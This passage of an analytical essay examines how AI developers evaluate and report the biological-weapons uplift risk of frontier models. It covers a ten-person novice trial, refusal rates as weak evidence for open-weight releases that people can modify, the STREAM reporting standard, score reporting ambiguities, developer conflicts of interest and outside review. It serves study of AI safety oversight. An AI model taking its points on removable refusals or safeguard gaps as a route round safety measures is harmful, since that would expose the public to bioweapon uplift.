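Even without a control group, if nearly everybody scores zero with a model, the model can't have helped the typical participant much. But the main worry is the few novices who might get a long way with a model. A developer would want to know if 1 novice in 10 could do so, and the person who scored 56 might be an example. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether Kimi K3 made the difference or whether that person would have done well anyway.

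Ten people are also far too few to rule out occasional success. Nobody with Beam got a high score, but if a quarter of novices could get one with Beam, a group of ten would still include no high scorers about 6 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 5 percent, Reflection would have needed to test about 59 people with Beam and find no high scores.

Low scores could have come from refusals too. On a separate test, Beam refused about 65 percent of high-risk biology requests, more than all but one of the other models. Refusals make a released product safer, but they are weaker evidence that an open-weight model is safe, because people can alter it after downloading it. A trial meant to support an open release should therefore measure what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

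The "Limited" rating may still be justified, because a marginal-risk argument requires only the weaker claim that Beam is not much more helpful than Kimi K3. The trial slightly supports that claim, and the benchmarks support it more. But Reflection could have used the same argument to clear Beam even if both models had been very dangerous. To find out whether they are, Reflection would have to ask Anthropic's other question, about the risk if every developer released models like its own. Anthropic answered both questions in February and gave the same rating each time.

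### What a reader needs in order to check a judgment

STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. It covers six subjects and is meant to help developers present results clearly and to help outsiders see whether a report contains enough detail to judge the tests.

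| Subject | What a reader should be able to find out | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which attacker and which step the test represents | Anthropic labels each test as relevant to known weapons, new ones or both |
| Construction and scoring | How many questions there are and what earns a mark | Reflection used 107 virology questions and gave no partial credit |
| Elicitation | Which version the testers used, with what tools and safeguards | Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version without safeguards |
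| The model's performance | How many attempts it had and how much the results varied | Reflection ran every automated benchmark three times |
| Comparison with people | Who they were and what conditions they worked under | The 57 people who took the RNA test had two to three hours |
| Interpretation | What the result means and what result would have changed the conclusion | Anthropic gives its reasons on CB-2 but no score that would have changed the verdict |

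Small omissions can make a score hard to interpret. In February Anthropic reported 0.89 and 0.912 on the two long virology tasks, each from the best of five attempts by an older model. In September it reported 0.81 and 0.87 for Mythos 5.1 without saying whether these were also the best of five. If they were, the newer model did worse, but if they were averages, it may have done much better. An average can be far lower than a best-attempt score. On one of its DNA tasks, Beam averaged 27.9 percent over all its attempts and 51.6 percent when only its best attempt at each problem counted.

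Even a routine update to a test can change which model looks stronger. Claude Opus 5 scored 59 percent and Mythos 5 scored 56 percent on the old version of Anthropic's virology test, but Opus 5 scored 55 percent and Mythos 5 scored 59 percent on the new version. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and readers can judge that for themselves because it published both sets of scores.

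STREAM is now less useful for the hardest decisions than it was in 2025, because it covers benchmarks and the verdict on Mythos 5.1 depended on red-teaming. Readers need similar information about red-teaming, including how many experts took part, their fields, what each concluded and which ratings would have changed the decision. Anthropic provides part of this by publishing its rating scale and plotting each expert's rating, so outsiders can see that one chemist found the model useless.

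Complete reporting of every test would not have revealed the gap that Anthropic found in August either. To see such a gap, readers need to know who can use the models and how thoroughly the developer has checked that its safeguards cover them. Some of these details would help attackers, so the developer can't publish everything, and a trusted outsider has to see the rest.

### When developers judge their own models

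The developer sets the threshold, picks the tests and the experts, decides how much weight each result deserves, and earns money if it releases the model. This gives it a lot of discretion. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated strong test results as insufficient, set no pass mark for the exercise closest to its threshold, and added two disqualifying weaknesses to its list after seeing how the model performed. Each choice is defensible, but a company that wanted to release a model could presumably always find some weakness that a leading specialist doesn't have.

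Mowshowitz sees signs that Mythos 5 provides considerable uplift and that Anthropic shifted its criteria somewhat in judging it. He also thinks Anthropic took the danger very seriously, because it put severe restrictions on biology anyway. In his view, leading developers will probably act on an obvious danger even if a model has not technically crossed a threshold, and will find a way round a threshold that they consider harmless to cross. He would rather they honoured the threshold in that case too.

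Precaution reduces the harm from a mistaken verdict. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biological safeguards as Mythos 5, although it had judged that neither model crossed CB-2, so much of the protection was already in place if that verdict was wrong. However, outsiders have to trust that the safeguards reach everyone they should, and from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not reach everyone. A developer can also end a voluntary precaution when it becomes expensive, and would find this easier if it had never declared the threshold crossed.

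Outside review addresses the conflict of interest more directly. METR (2026), which had access to unpublished material, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on the risk from AI that automates research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The conclusion could still be right, but a company is unlikely to publish such a criticism of itself. The review did not cover weapons. For Mythos 5.1, outside organisations built tests, graded answers and took part in red-teaming, but Anthropic reports no outside judgment on whether the model crossed CB-2. It does report that METR's findings on automated research were consistent with its own.

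Qualified reviewers exist, such as SecureBio, which has carried out several biosecurity assessments before release, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and publishes the principles it follows as an independent evaluator. To review a CB-2 verdict well, a reviewer would need the unredacted expert reports, enough time before the release, and a promise that they could publish any disagreement. Reviewers may depend on developers for access and income, so governments or foundations would ideally pay for some of this work.

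The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can order an outside audit of the risk reports, had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft. The review took 24 minutes and included the objection that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", which Anthropic published. This was worth doing, but a company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

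Publication has probably helped the most so far. People know about the contractor gap because Anthropic disclosed it, and Mowshowitz counts the disclosures modestly in the company's favour even though the failures were bad. If critics treated every admission as proof of recklessness, developers would admit less. Reflection also deserves some credit for publishing the scores that show why its trial can't support its conclusion. But a correction after release can't change who already has an open-weight model.
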